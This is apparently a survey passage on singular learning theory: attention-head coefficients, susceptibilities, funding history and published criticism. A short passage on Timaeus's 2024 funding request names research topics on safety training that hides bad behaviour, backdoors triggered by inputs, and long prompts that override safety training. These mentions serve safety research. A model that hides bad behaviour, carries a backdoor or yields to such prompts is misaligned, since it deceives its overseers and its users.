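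Hoogland and colleagues fixed the boundaries from the coefficient alone, so they could not move them to fit the behaviour. This was a good design, but it does not establish a cause. They searched for changes within each stage using many measures, and a search that wide is likely to find something in a stage of reasonable length. They claim that most of the stages coincide with meaningful changes. The paper also appears under a title with "and" in place of "Drives", which describes the evidence better.

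The estimator's assumptions also fail during training, since the weights are usually not at a local minimum. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable values with a strong pull. In some stages the coefficient fell instead of rising, so those stages fail the previous section's test for a corresponding Bayesian transition. Hoogland and colleagues noted that the smaller terms may play a role, and wrote that the general connection between the posterior's stages and those of deep learning "remains to be understood".

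*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the local learning coefficient, λ, to grokking, the delayed switch from memorizing to generalizing. It treats the switch as a choice between basins, the separate low regions of the loss. A theory of volumes could help most with grokking because a network that memorizes and one that generalizes can have the same training loss but different values of λ.

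### Coefficients for single attention heads

A single local learning coefficient for a whole network cannot show which part is changing. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), Wang, Hoogland and colleagues therefore changed the estimator. To measure one attention head, they let the sampler move only that head's weights. To measure how much a head matters for one kind of text, such as computer code, they calculated the loss on that text alone.

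Wang and colleagues applied both versions of the refined local learning coefficient to the attention heads in the two-layer language model of Hoogland and colleagues. The heads' coefficients followed similar curves early in training and then separated. A standard clustering algorithm sorted the curves into groups that matched the heads' functions, which Wang and colleagues had identified by other means. In the second layer, heads with lower coefficients tended to carry out simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets. Heads with higher coefficients had memorized more multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that may have gaps between them.

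Wang and colleagues used the version of the coefficient for particular texts to compare two induction heads. The heads had nearly equal coefficients on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code, so the researchers inferred that it specialized in patterns common in code. To test this, they disabled each head in turn and examined the texts on which the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher coefficient on code, these texts contained more punctuation and special characters, as predicted. This is better evidence than matching curves, because disabling heads does not involve the estimator.

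Wang and colleagues used the same approach to find a circuit, a group of components that work together. A one-layer network can predict simple multigrams but not more complex ones, which may need heads in different layers to work together. They trained a one-layer model and measured the larger model's heads on text that the one-layer model generated. Any head that shifted away from simple multigrams should show a falling coefficient on this text.

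Starting in the third stage, the coefficients of the multigram heads in the first layer fell while those in the second layer rose. The second-layer coefficients later fell too, but much less. Wang and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the first-layer heads had switched from predicting simple multigrams directly to predicting complex ones together with the second layer, and supported this interpretation with other interpretability methods.

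Wang and colleagues warned that nobody knows the true coefficients in a transformer, so they could not guarantee their estimates and had reason to believe only that the order of the heads was right. The experiment shows that the estimator can help researchers find structure worth examining, even if its values don't equal Watanabe's λ. It would support the theory more strongly if simpler measures failed at the same task. In appendices, Wang and colleagues compared their results with those of second-derivative and ablation (component-disabling) methods.

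### From measuring structure to choosing data

The newest experiments measure how a network would respond to a change in its training data. Suppose a developer replaces a small share h of the training data with text of another kind, so that the loss L becomes L + h·ΔL. Let φ be any quantity that depends on the weights, such as the loss when only one attention head varies. Near the trained weights, at inverse temperature β, the average of φ over the posterior changes at the rate

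−nβ · (posterior covariance of φ and ΔL).

Physicists call this rate a susceptibility, and the identity is a case of the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. With it, researchers can predict the response to many different changes from one run of the sampler on the original data, without retraining.

In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a transformer with 3 million parameters. They calculated how each head would respond to more code, more legal text and other changes in the data, and split each response into contributions from individual tokens. The results separated multigram heads from induction heads. Earlier work had already identified both types, so this result is a test of the method.

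In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon and five co-authors grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in language models and compared the groups with the features that sparse autoencoders find. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, few of which are active at once. Half of the groups matched such a feature. Two very different methods are unlikely to agree this often by chance. The other half could be structure that the autoencoders missed or noise from the sampler, and the comparison cannot distinguish between the two.

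Influence functions, which estimate how a training example affects a particular prediction, are a special case. *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, a primer by Elliott and Murfet (2026), takes φ to be the loss on one example and the change in the data to be extra weight on another. The response is then the covariance of the two losses over the posterior. In a regular model, this covariance reduces for large samples to the classical influence function, which multiplies the two examples' gradients by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives. That inverse does not exist in a singular model, but the covariance does. The theory therefore gives a concrete reason to prefer the covariance, though its advantage depends on how well the sampler explores the posterior.

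*Patterning* (2026) reverses the calculation and starts from a structure the developer wants. Given a table of susceptibilities, which shows how each structure responds to each kind of data, one can solve for the mixture of data that should produce the desired response. Of these experiments, this comes closest to Timaeus's aim of understanding how training data give rise to behaviour. *Patterning* also targets the local learning coefficient, because the posterior favours the solution with the lowest coefficient among those with equal loss.

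A two-parameter example shows how data can change the learning coefficient λ. Suppose the loss near one solution is u² + v⁴, which has λ = 3/4. Adding a few examples that are more sensitive to v could change the loss to u² + v⁴ + h·v², which has λ = 1. The solution still fits perfectly, but its free energy rises by up to ¼ log n, or 3.5 at a million observations, so the posterior would shift towards a rival solution whose loss the new examples don't affect. This shift requires h to be well above 1/√n, or 0.001 at a million observations, because below that value the v⁴ term still determines the volume of the low-loss region.

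An intervention of this kind can provide stronger evidence than a matching curve, because the experimenter chooses how to change the data and then observes what forms. The calculated susceptibilities may still not predict the result of training, because they describe small changes in the data, and the response to a larger change may not be proportional. They also describe the posterior around weights that a network already has, so they cannot show whether gradient descent would reach the solution that the new data favour.

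## Who paid for the work, 1997 to 2026

For 27 years Watanabe funded his research with small public grants, with one large exception. Alignment researchers who took up his theory relied first on private donors and later also on the British government. Grant records show how much money arrived, when, and sometimes who decided to give it. They are weak evidence of whether the science was right, because applicants write most of the text and reviewers usually judge a plan before any results exist.

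### Public grants in Japan

Watanabe's grants came from KAKENHI, the Japanese government's main programme for research that scholars propose themselves. According to *Grants-in-Aid for Scientific Research*, a 2018 brochure from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, KAKENHI provides more than half of the government's competitive research funding and had a budget of ¥228.4 billion in fiscal 2017. NII lists eight KAKENHI projects under Watanabe's name. He led seven of them, and the physicist Yoshiyuki Kabashima led the other, which began in 2013.

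| Funder | Fiscal years | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAKENHI, category C | 1997–1999 | ¥2.1 million | Approximating signals with neural networks, mixtures and wavelets |
| KAKENHI, category C | 2000–2002 | ¥3.9 million | Mathematical foundation of singular learning machines |
| KAKENHI, category C | 2003–2006 | ¥2.9 million | Algebraic geometry in learning theory, including variational Bayes |
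| KAKENHI, priority areas | 2006–2009 | ¥45.8 million | Relation between training and generalization errors |
| KAKENHI, category C | 2011–2014 | ¥3.38 million | Estimating the free energy of singular models |
| KAKENHI, innovative areas | 2013–2017 | ¥31.6 million in the first three years | Finding sparse structure in data (Kabashima's project) |
| KAKENHI, category C | 2015–2019 | ¥4.16 million | Comparing generalization error with marginal likelihood |
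| KAKENHI, category C | 2021–2023 | ¥1.82 million | Improving WBIC |

The seven grants that Watanabe led total ¥64.06 million, or about $580,000 at 110 yen to the dollar, roughly the average rate over the period. The priority-area grant accounts for 71% of the total, and the other six averaged about ¥830,000 a year, or $7,500. Watanabe held a post at the Tokyo Institute of Technology throughout, so the grants did not have to cover his salary. KAKEN does not list his share of Kabashima's project, and most of the journal articles that NII links to both him and that project are not about singular learning theory.

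Watanabe's major results did not need large grants. KAKEN's *Sovable Models of Finite Multi-resolution analysis* lists the 1999 NeurIPS paper among the products of project number 09680362, the signal processing project of 1997 to 1999. The project's budget was ¥300,000 in fiscal 1999, when Watanabe presented the free energy theorem at that conference. WBIC came from the ¥3.38 million project, according to KAKEN. The five-year project in KAKEN's *Difference between marginal likelihood and generalization error as statistical model evaluation* produced his 2018 textbook. These listings show only that the researcher credited the grant. A proof needs little equipment, so Watanabe might have found the same theorem without the money.

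The abstracts are unreliable on the mathematics. The KAKEN entry for 2000 to 2002 gives the generalization error as a log n − (b − 1) log log n + c, which is the formula for the free energy.

The priority-area grant paid ¥4.6 million in 2006 and between ¥13 million and ¥14 million in each of the next three years. In *Establishment of Information Physics based on algebraic geometry*, Watanabe (2010) reported success on all three of his aims, which were to find how training and generalization errors behave and relate to each other, to develop algorithms for sampling singular posteriors, and to measure the accuracy of approximations that need less computation. He counted 17 journal papers, 37 conference presentations and the 2009 book as the project's output.

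He cited the book and five invited talks as signs of recognition. He added that algebraic statisticians now knew the work as original research from Japan that did not imitate foreign work. Researchers have reason to state their results as broadly as they can in a final report to a funder, and this one repeats his earlier claim that the relation between the errors holds for any true distribution. It omits the reservation about the finite-variance condition that he published the same year.

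Watanabe first mentioned alignment in his official reporting at the end of the last of the seven grants. In his 2021 outline for the project, he hoped its results would spread around the world as WAIC had, but did not mention alignment. In the final Japanese summary, also in KAKEN, he added that the results form part of a mathematical foundation for AI alignment. He made this remark under the heading of academic and social importance, where applicants have reason to name a topical use, and the English summary of results leaves it out. The new interest had not brought him more money. After the 30% supplement for the university's overheads, which the totals since 2011 include, this grant left ¥1.4 million for research over three years, the lowest annual amount of the seven.

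None of these entries includes reviewers' comments, so they do not show why the work was funded. Watanabe held stable university posts throughout, as an associate professor when the first grant began and as a full professor from 2001 until the last one ended. The KAKEN entry for *Establishment of Algebraic Geometrical Methods in Statistical Learning Theory* lists Keisuke Yamazaki, who held a junior post at the same institute, as co-investigator.

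Some of the people continuing the work in Japan are outside universities. Kyushu University's *Singular Learning Theory and Related Topics* announces a grant for a one-day workshop on 20 November 2026, under a scheme for young researchers and students. The amount of the grant is unclear. The workshop's leader is Naoki Hayashi, who calculated the learning coefficient of latent Dirichlet allocation and now works at Toyota's central research laboratory.

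### Private donors and the first alignment grants

Alignment funders paid people who had no university salary. Liam Carroll wrote his introductory posts in 2023 on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Lightspeed Grants later supported him as an independent researcher, according to Gradient Institute's page *Liam Carroll*, which doesn't give the amount.

Timaeus started in October 2023 with $142,000 from Manifund, a website through which donors fund projects. Manifund also gives some individuals, called regrantors, a budget to distribute as they see fit. Timaeus named Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch as the main people behind the grant. Hubinger was well placed to judge the applicant but was not independent, because he had supervised Hoogland at MATS and was one of the new organisation's two advisers.

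| Funder | Years | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2023 | Unclear | Carroll's introductory posts |
| Lightspeed Grants | Before Carroll joined the Gradient Institute | Unclear | Carroll's research on developmental interpretability |
| Manifund | 2023 | $142,000 | Starting Timaeus |
| Manifund, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Long-Term Future Fund, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | October 2023 to mid-2024 | $800,000 together | Running Timaeus until the end of 2024 |
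| Manifund | 2024 | $80,680 | Applying the theory to safety problems |
| UK AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund | After the 2024 request | No separate figures | Most of Timaeus's later costs |

Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker. The $800,000 probably includes the launch grant. Timaeus does not say how much of this sum or the later support came from each funder, so those amounts would have to come from the funders' own lists of grants.

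### A request for $670,000

The best-documented funding decision concerns Timaeus' mid-2024 proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*. Timaeus asked for $670,000 for eight months of work, including $500,000 for staff and $55,000 for computing. The rest was for travel, a reserve, and the fees of the charity that administered Timaeus' grants.

Timaeus wrote that it was now confident in developmental interpretability as a research agenda, and that the local learning coefficient was ready for models with billions of parameters. It promised four projects, which would study:

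- whether safety training hides bad behaviour instead of removing it, because training favours simple changes;
- whether the coefficient can reveal a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers;
- how a long prompt full of examples can override a model's safety training;
- how to build a test that looks at a model's internal computation as well as its answers.

Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research organisation FAR AI, backed the request despite some doubts. He was impressed by how quickly Timaeus had built a team and produced research, and gave it some credit for making the study of networks during training more popular. But he had not evaluated the research in depth, and he did not understand singular learning theory well enough to judge whether the approach could work. He also had "some background skepticism of this category of approaches". He had seen elegant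 approximations, such as the neural tangent kernel (a theory of very wide networks), explain little in practice. If the approach was a dead end, he expected Timaeus to notice and move to something else.

Gleave also disclosed two conflicts of interest. He advised Timaeus informally about once a month, and Hoogland worked from an office that FAR AI ran, so FAR AI might earn a little rent if Timaeus grew. Austin Chen, who approved the grant for Manifund, wrote that Manifund accepts such conflicts if people declare them, and that Timaeus had been one of its regrantors' favourite projects the year before. Gleave's support was thus a judgement of the team and is little evidence about the theory.

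Timaeus received $80,680, or 12% of what it had asked for. This was less than the $100,000 it had budgeted just to finish projects that already had some funding. In August 2026 Hoogland closed the project with an account of each promise:

- **Safety training and simplicity.** The conceptual part became a position paper, and the applied part continues in *Patterning*.
- **Backdoors.** Timaeus built no detector. Someone else independently completed a similar project, using a Bayesian form of influence function.
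- **Long prompts.** Timaeus did not do this project, though it studied related questions elsewhere.
- **The internal test.** Timaeus worked on it with the UK AI Security Institute and expected to finish by March 2025, but never published it. Some of the ideas went into a paper on compressing networks, which the institute funded.

Hoogland attributed these changes to the shortage of money and to new priorities that arose during the research. It is unclear from the record how much each contributed, or whether the full $670,000 would have paid for the four projects. Timaeus did report in February 2025 that it had scaled its methods to models with billions of parameters. Readers can compare the promises, the evaluator's doubts and the outcome on this page, but not in the KAKENHI entries.

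### Staff, salaries and university posts

Timaeus grew from four people in October 2023 to the equivalent of 6.5 full-time staff in mid-2024 and eight people in February 2025, when it expected to have up to 12 soon. Its funding grew faster, from the $800,000 that had to last about 14 months to about $2.5 million for 2025 alone. The 2025 sum is more than four times the total of Watanabe's seven grants, but the comparison exaggerates the difference in resources because most of Timaeus's money went on staff.

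In early 2025 Timaeus advertised full-time jobs for a research lead, two research scientists and an engineer, at salaries between $70,000 and $140,000. Applicants did not need to know singular learning theory in depth.

Timaeus also funds a researcher's post jointly with the Gradient Institute, a non-profit research institute in Sydney that advises Australian companies and government on AI policy. Carroll joined the institute in this post and works on tools for checking the safety of AI systems. Timaeus saw the partnership as a way to get its findings to policymakers.

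The most notable change in university employment came when Murfet left a tenured position for one at Timaeus that depended on grants. His move shows how much confidence he had in the programme.

The amount of funding changed again in 2026, when Timaeus merged into Resolution. Resolution's founders announced that they aimed to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, and at least ten times more if they could show that many lines of research could run in parallel. They expected most of the benefit to come from automating research, which requires spending a lot on AI models. In July 2026, Pirate Wires reported a $160 million grant, but singular learning theory is only one of Resolution's bets, so the grant can't be treated as a measure of support for the theory.

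The UK AI Security Institute gave grants to Timaeus, and its Alignment Team ran the £30 million Alignment Project, a funding programme for alignment research. Three of Resolution's seven founders came from the institute and four from Timaeus. The three from the institute had seen Timaeus's research closely before they chose to work with its people, so their choice is a stronger endorsement than a grant alone. However, they can no longer serve as independent judges of the work.

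## Reception by machine learning researchers and published criticism since 2020

Machine learning journals and conferences have accepted most of the Melbourne group's main papers, several of them more than a year after the first version appeared. The most detailed criticism has come from posts and comments on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

### Publication and use outside the group

| Paper | First version | Publication |
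|---|---|---|
| Murfet and colleagues, on networks as singular models | October 2020 | *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*, 2023 |
| *The Local Learning Coefficient* | August 2023 | AISTATS conference, 2025 |
| Chen and colleagues, on the toy model of superposition | October 2023 | Preprint |
| Hoogland and colleagues, on stages in transformers | February 2024 | *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, July 2025 |
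| Wang and colleagues, on attention heads | 2024 | ICLR conference, 2025 |

Acceptance means that referees found a paper sound enough to publish, but it is little evidence of what they thought of the theory behind it. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, for example, asks referees whether the evidence supports the claims and does not require them to judge the importance of the results. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025) appeared there, and the published abstract reports only "suggestive evidence" of a link between the geometry of the loss and the stages of training.

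In the journal version of their 2020 paper, Murfet and colleagues wrote that the theory had made "little inroads" into deep learning theory. Independent use has grown since then but is still modest. Max Hennick and Stijn De Baerdemacker of the University of New Brunswick applied the theory to stochastic gradient descent in a paper accepted at ICLR 2026. *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) uses the local learning coefficient to interpret grokking in quadratic networks. Mathematicians who calculate learning coefficients have also taken an interest. The introduction to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* mentions the study of training as a use for the coefficients beyond model selection.

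### Whether the theory explains generalization

In November 2023, Joar Skalse, who had attended the Berkeley meeting that June, published a long critique titled *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He accepted Watanabe's theorems but disputed their importance for deep learning.

He began with a network that has 500,000 weights and trains on 50,000 images of handwritten digits. Such a network can represent many functions that fit the training images and fail on new ones, yet training usually finds a function that generalizes. The classical formula d/(2n), where d is the number of weights and n is the number of training images, gives an error of 5 units of log loss per image, although assigning equal probability to all ten digits gives a loss of only 2.3. Replacing d/2 with λ can make the predicted error far smaller.

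Skalse objected that a low λ does not have to go with a simple function. His example is a model with 15 parameters that computes polynomials of degree four:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Skalse considered a learner whose only training example is x = 1, y = 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it, and most people would guess the constant 1. But the constant requires a product of five parameters to equal 1, while x⁴ fixes only θ₁ and leaves many ways to make the other products zero. Skalse concluded that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, so the learner is biased towards a complex function.

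Strictly, λ is 5/2 for each of these solutions once there are enough different inputs to determine all five polynomial coefficients, because a product of parameters contributes 1/2 whether its true value is 0 or 1. The solutions differ instead in the multiplicity m, which is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant. At a tolerance ε, the volume of parameters that nearly compute x⁴ is therefore larger by a factor that grows like the fourth power of log(1/ε). Skalse's conclusion about the bias still holds, for a slightly different reason. A two-parameter model, a·x⁴ + b³, illustrates his point with λ itself, which is 2/3 if the true function is x⁴ and 1 if it is the constant 1.

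Murfet answered at length in the comments on *My criticism of singular learning theory*. He said that λ measures the cost of refining an almost correct parameter within a given model. It does not measure the simplicity of a function in itself, as Kolmogorov complexity does by taking the length of the shortest program that computes the function. Murfet then split the puzzle into two questions:

- How can a model with very many parameters generalize at all? Murfet thought the theory came close to answering this, although gaps remained concerning finite data, gradient descent and the finite-variance condition.
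- Why do neural networks in particular generalize on real data? Any answer must use some fact about neural networks. The theory had such facts only for tanh networks, shallow ReLU networks and deep linear networks, and Murfet called these results "far from resolving" the question.

Skalse replied that the second point was exactly his criticism, and he later added a note to his post recommending Murfet's comment. They agreed that the theory makes the second question more precise. If a trained network resembles a random draw from the posterior, its test loss is about L + (λ + ν)/n, where L is the loss of the best nearby parameter and ν is the singular fluctuation. The remaining question is why λ + ν is small for neural networks on natural data.

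Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to Skalse's claim that the theory ignores how parameters map to functions. The learning coefficient depends on that map, on the prior and on the true distribution, and Watanabe's λ/n law describes generalization. Forré suggested that the real complaint was that deep learning researchers want to know something else.

Other commenters argued that neural networks differ from Skalse's polynomial. If a network with three hidden units generated the data and a network with four learns from them, the extra unit gives the solution more freedom and a lower λ. The exact values for the two-unit tanh network fit this argument, since λ is 2/3 when the true function is zero and 2 when it needs both units. Skalse thought low λ and simplicity probably do go together in neural networks, but said this was an additional assumption about the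 architecture and the world. Graziani's result for polynomial networks is a reason for caution even for neural networks, since λ need not drop where the set of functions crosses itself.

Skalse's own explanation for why neural networks generalize was that simple functions occupy most of a network's parameter space, so training tends to find them. He argued that accepting this makes singular learning theory unnecessary. One reader objected that, by a general argument from coding theory, any simply described map from parameters to functions gives little volume to very complex functions. This also holds for polynomial models that generalize badly, so it cannot explain why neural networks do better.

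Murfet also called Skalse's criticism of the messaging fair. He had met people at the Berkeley meeting and elsewhere who believed the second question was solved, and he accepted that the theory's supporters were partly responsible for this misunderstanding. Carroll defended the title of his post on Occam's razor, saying that hardly anyone knew the theory when he wrote it, so it was reasonable to attract attention first and explain the details later.

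The misunderstanding persists in the summary on FAR AI's page for Hoogland's talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, which opens by claiming that the theory "explains why neural networks generalize". Since 2023 researchers have calculated more coefficients, including Aoyagi's for deep linear networks, but nobody has shown why natural data should lead to a small λ + ν.

### Results for unlimited data

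Skalse's second objection was that the theorems concern the limit of unlimited data, where he saw nothing mysterious about generalization. Classical learning theory uses the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs a model can label in every possible way. If the training examples greatly outnumber the VC dimension, a model that fits them as well as it can will also do nearly as well as possible on new examples. But this result is an upper bound for the worst case, whereas λ/n is the leading term of the actual average error, including its constant. Another commenter noted that neural networks perform far better than the classical bounds guarantee.

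Skalse also doubted that the posterior concentrates at singular points in practice. His example was the loss min(|x|, |y|), which is zero on two crossing lines and has corners, as the losses of ReLU networks do. For x and y between −1 and 1, the table gives the share of low-loss parameters that lie in the central square where |x| and |y| are both below 0.1.

| Tolerance for the loss | Loss min(\|x\|, \|y\|) | Loss x²y² |
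|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10% | 7% |
| 0.000001 | 10% | 42% |
| 0.000000000001 | 10% | 69% |

For the smooth loss, the central square's share of the posterior tends to 100%, but very slowly. Since the tolerance is about 1/n, the square would hold no more than its ordinary share at 1,000 observations. This supports Skalse's argument for crossings where the smallest ratio is tied. The posterior concentrates faster where the singular point itself has a smaller λ than its surroundings.

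In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob raised two further problems with applying the large-sample formulas to real networks. First, networks have so many parameters that the approximation error at finite n can be very large, perhaps exponential in the number of parameters, d. Part of the difficulty is that the "bounded terms" in the free energy formula are bounded as n grows but can increase with d. In the earlier WBIC example, the wide prior adds 2.3 to the omitted terms for each normal mean, so with d means the formula omits 2.3d, while the leading term is only 3.45d at 1,000 observations.

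The second problem Vaintrob raises is that the theorem requires an exact singularity. The earlier loss u² + v⁴ + h·v² with h = 0.001 has an exact λ of 1, but its noise-free free energy grows with log n at a rate of about 0.77 at 10,000 observations, 0.87 at a million and 0.99 at 100 million. For most practical sample sizes, the λ of 3/4 for the nearby singular loss u² + v⁴ is a better guide than the exact λ. Approximate singularities can therefore matter in real networks, as the theory's users hope, but the theorem does not establish how closely a real network must approach one.

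Murfet holds that experiments must decide whether the approximation is good enough. In his reply to Skalse, he cited the toy model of superposition, where the free energy formula worked surprisingly well with a few hundred observations. But that network has only 18 parameters, so the test does not cover networks with more weights than training examples.

The dispute resumed in 2026 in the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a post about deep learning theory in general. One critic argued that an overparameterized network is the opposite of singular learning theory's large-sample limit. He guessed that such networks usually generalize correctly at sample sizes where the terms the theory neglects are still larger than the ones it keeps. Murfet objected to calling it a theory of the infinite limit, since physicists and statisticians routinely use asymptotic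 expansions at finite sizes. Researchers can test the critic's guess on models that have more parameters than data but are small enough to calculate the free energy accurately.

### Gradient descent and the posterior

Skalse did not object to the theory's Bayesian assumption because he thought gradient descent was similar enough to Bayesian sampling in practice. Murfet told him that he probably considered the gap larger than Skalse did. In 2020, Murfet and colleagues had already listed the relation between the two methods as an open problem.

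Some critics' main objection is that no known mechanism draws stochastic gradient descent to singular points. *My impression of singular learning theory* makes this argument and adds that a random walk at a fixed temperature already accounts for the geometry of the loss, so it is unclear what the theory contributes.

At least one mechanism keeps the weights near a singular point once they are there. Stochastic gradient descent gets its noise from the random choice of training examples. At a parameter that reproduces the true function, the covariance of this noise is proportional to the Fisher information matrix. For the network a·tanh(bx) with zero as the true function, every entry of that matrix is zero at the origin, so the noise vanishes there and the weights do not move. Langevin dynamics, the usual sampling method, adds noise of the same size everywhere.

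In *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, Corlouer (2024) tested on toy landscapes whether the parameters that stochastic gradient descent reaches after many steps follow the posterior, and found that they sometimes did not. The main effect was that training slowed down or got stuck at degenerate points. This is not equivalent to posterior sampling, because where the weights get stuck also depends on where they started and on the learning rate.

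In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) offered the most direct theoretical link so far between training and the Bayesian posterior. They modelled the late phase of training as diffusion through a porous medium such as rock, where a particle can move only through connected gaps. The gaps represent regions of low loss, whose shape depends on the degeneracies. They concluded that, for reasonable settings, the weights settle into a local distribution close to a tempered posterior (one with an inverse temperature β other than 1), adjusted for which regions training can reach. They also tested the diffusion model on several networks and data sets.

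In the more cautious ICLR 2026 version, Hennick and De Baerdemacker limit the result to plain stochastic gradient descent and say that the local distribution is a tempered posterior "if it exists". The result also does not justify using λ alone to predict test error. By Watanabe's formulas, n times the average error of a single network drawn at inverse temperature β tends to λ/β + ν, so at a low temperature the singular fluctuation ν can matter more than λ.

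Because exact Bayesian inference is infeasible for large networks, *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) instead studies how singularities affect the algorithms people actually use, in the limit of small learning rates. It analyzes the training loss for a fixed sample, whereas Watanabe's λ describes the average loss under the true distribution. This brings the mathematics closer to practice, since a network with more weights than examples usually has a large set of weights that fit every example. What happens along sets of near-minimizers, where the loss is small but not zero, remains an open question.

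An outside commentator suggested in *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) that gradient noise might make the theory more relevant. If two settings of the weights differ in loss by less than the noise in the gradients, the optimizer cannot distinguish them, so a region can be effectively singular for the optimizer even if the exact loss is not flat there. The learning rate and batch size affect the amount of noise, so they would also influence the effective complexity of the trained network. This fits the experiment in which a higher learning rate and smaller batches gave lower estimated coefficients, but the argument is informal.

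In the 2026 discussion, Murfet said he expected the gap to look less profound in time. He thought that comparing the posterior probabilities of regions would describe the statistics of gradient descent to a significant degree, but acknowledged that this work was still to be done. Theory has made progress on the question since 2020, but so far only for plain gradient descent and local behaviour. It can't yet predict which of several distant regions training will end up in.

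### Whether the estimates are reliable

The critic in the 2026 discussion also said he would not be surprised if the usual estimates were far from the true learning coefficient. Nina Rimsky and Vaintrob had earlier reported a more encouraging result. They tried the estimator at a hackathon in Melbourne in October 2023, two months after Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023) published its first version in *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*. They used networks that learn to add numbers modulo a prime, a task whose learned solution is well understood. In *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, they wrote that the estimates were right up to a small and roughly constant factor, which is enough to compare networks but does not confirm the absolute values.

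*From Global to Local* (2025) later compared sampling methods systematically. Few theoretical guarantees exist that samplers converge when the loss is degenerate, so the paper tested them on deep linear networks, where Aoyagi's formula gives the true learning coefficient. The best method was Langevin dynamics with RMSProp, which adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. This method worked on networks of up to about 100 million parameters.

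Taking larger steps for weights with small gradients helps because one step size rarely suits every direction. If the loss curves 10,000 times as strongly in one direction as in another, a step small enough for the steep direction needs roughly 10,000 times as many repetitions to explore the flat one. The adjustment reduces this imbalance. Researchers close to Timaeus, including Hoogland, produced the benchmark, but its exact coefficients do not depend on their judgement.

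For large networks with nonlinear units, the position has changed less, because researchers still lack exact values to test a sampler against.

### Place in surveys

*Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, from November 2023, and the review of technical AI safety for 2024 both list the theory and link to the sceptical post *My impression of singular learning theory*, which raises the objection about gradient descent. *Math for AI safety* includes the theory among its open problems.

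Singular learning theory is more marginal in general discussions of deep learning theory. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, which followed a review of the paper *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, praises work on networks of unlimited width or depth. In the comments, a reader asked whether singular learning theory had already explained why overparameterized networks generalize, and Murfet answered that it had not.
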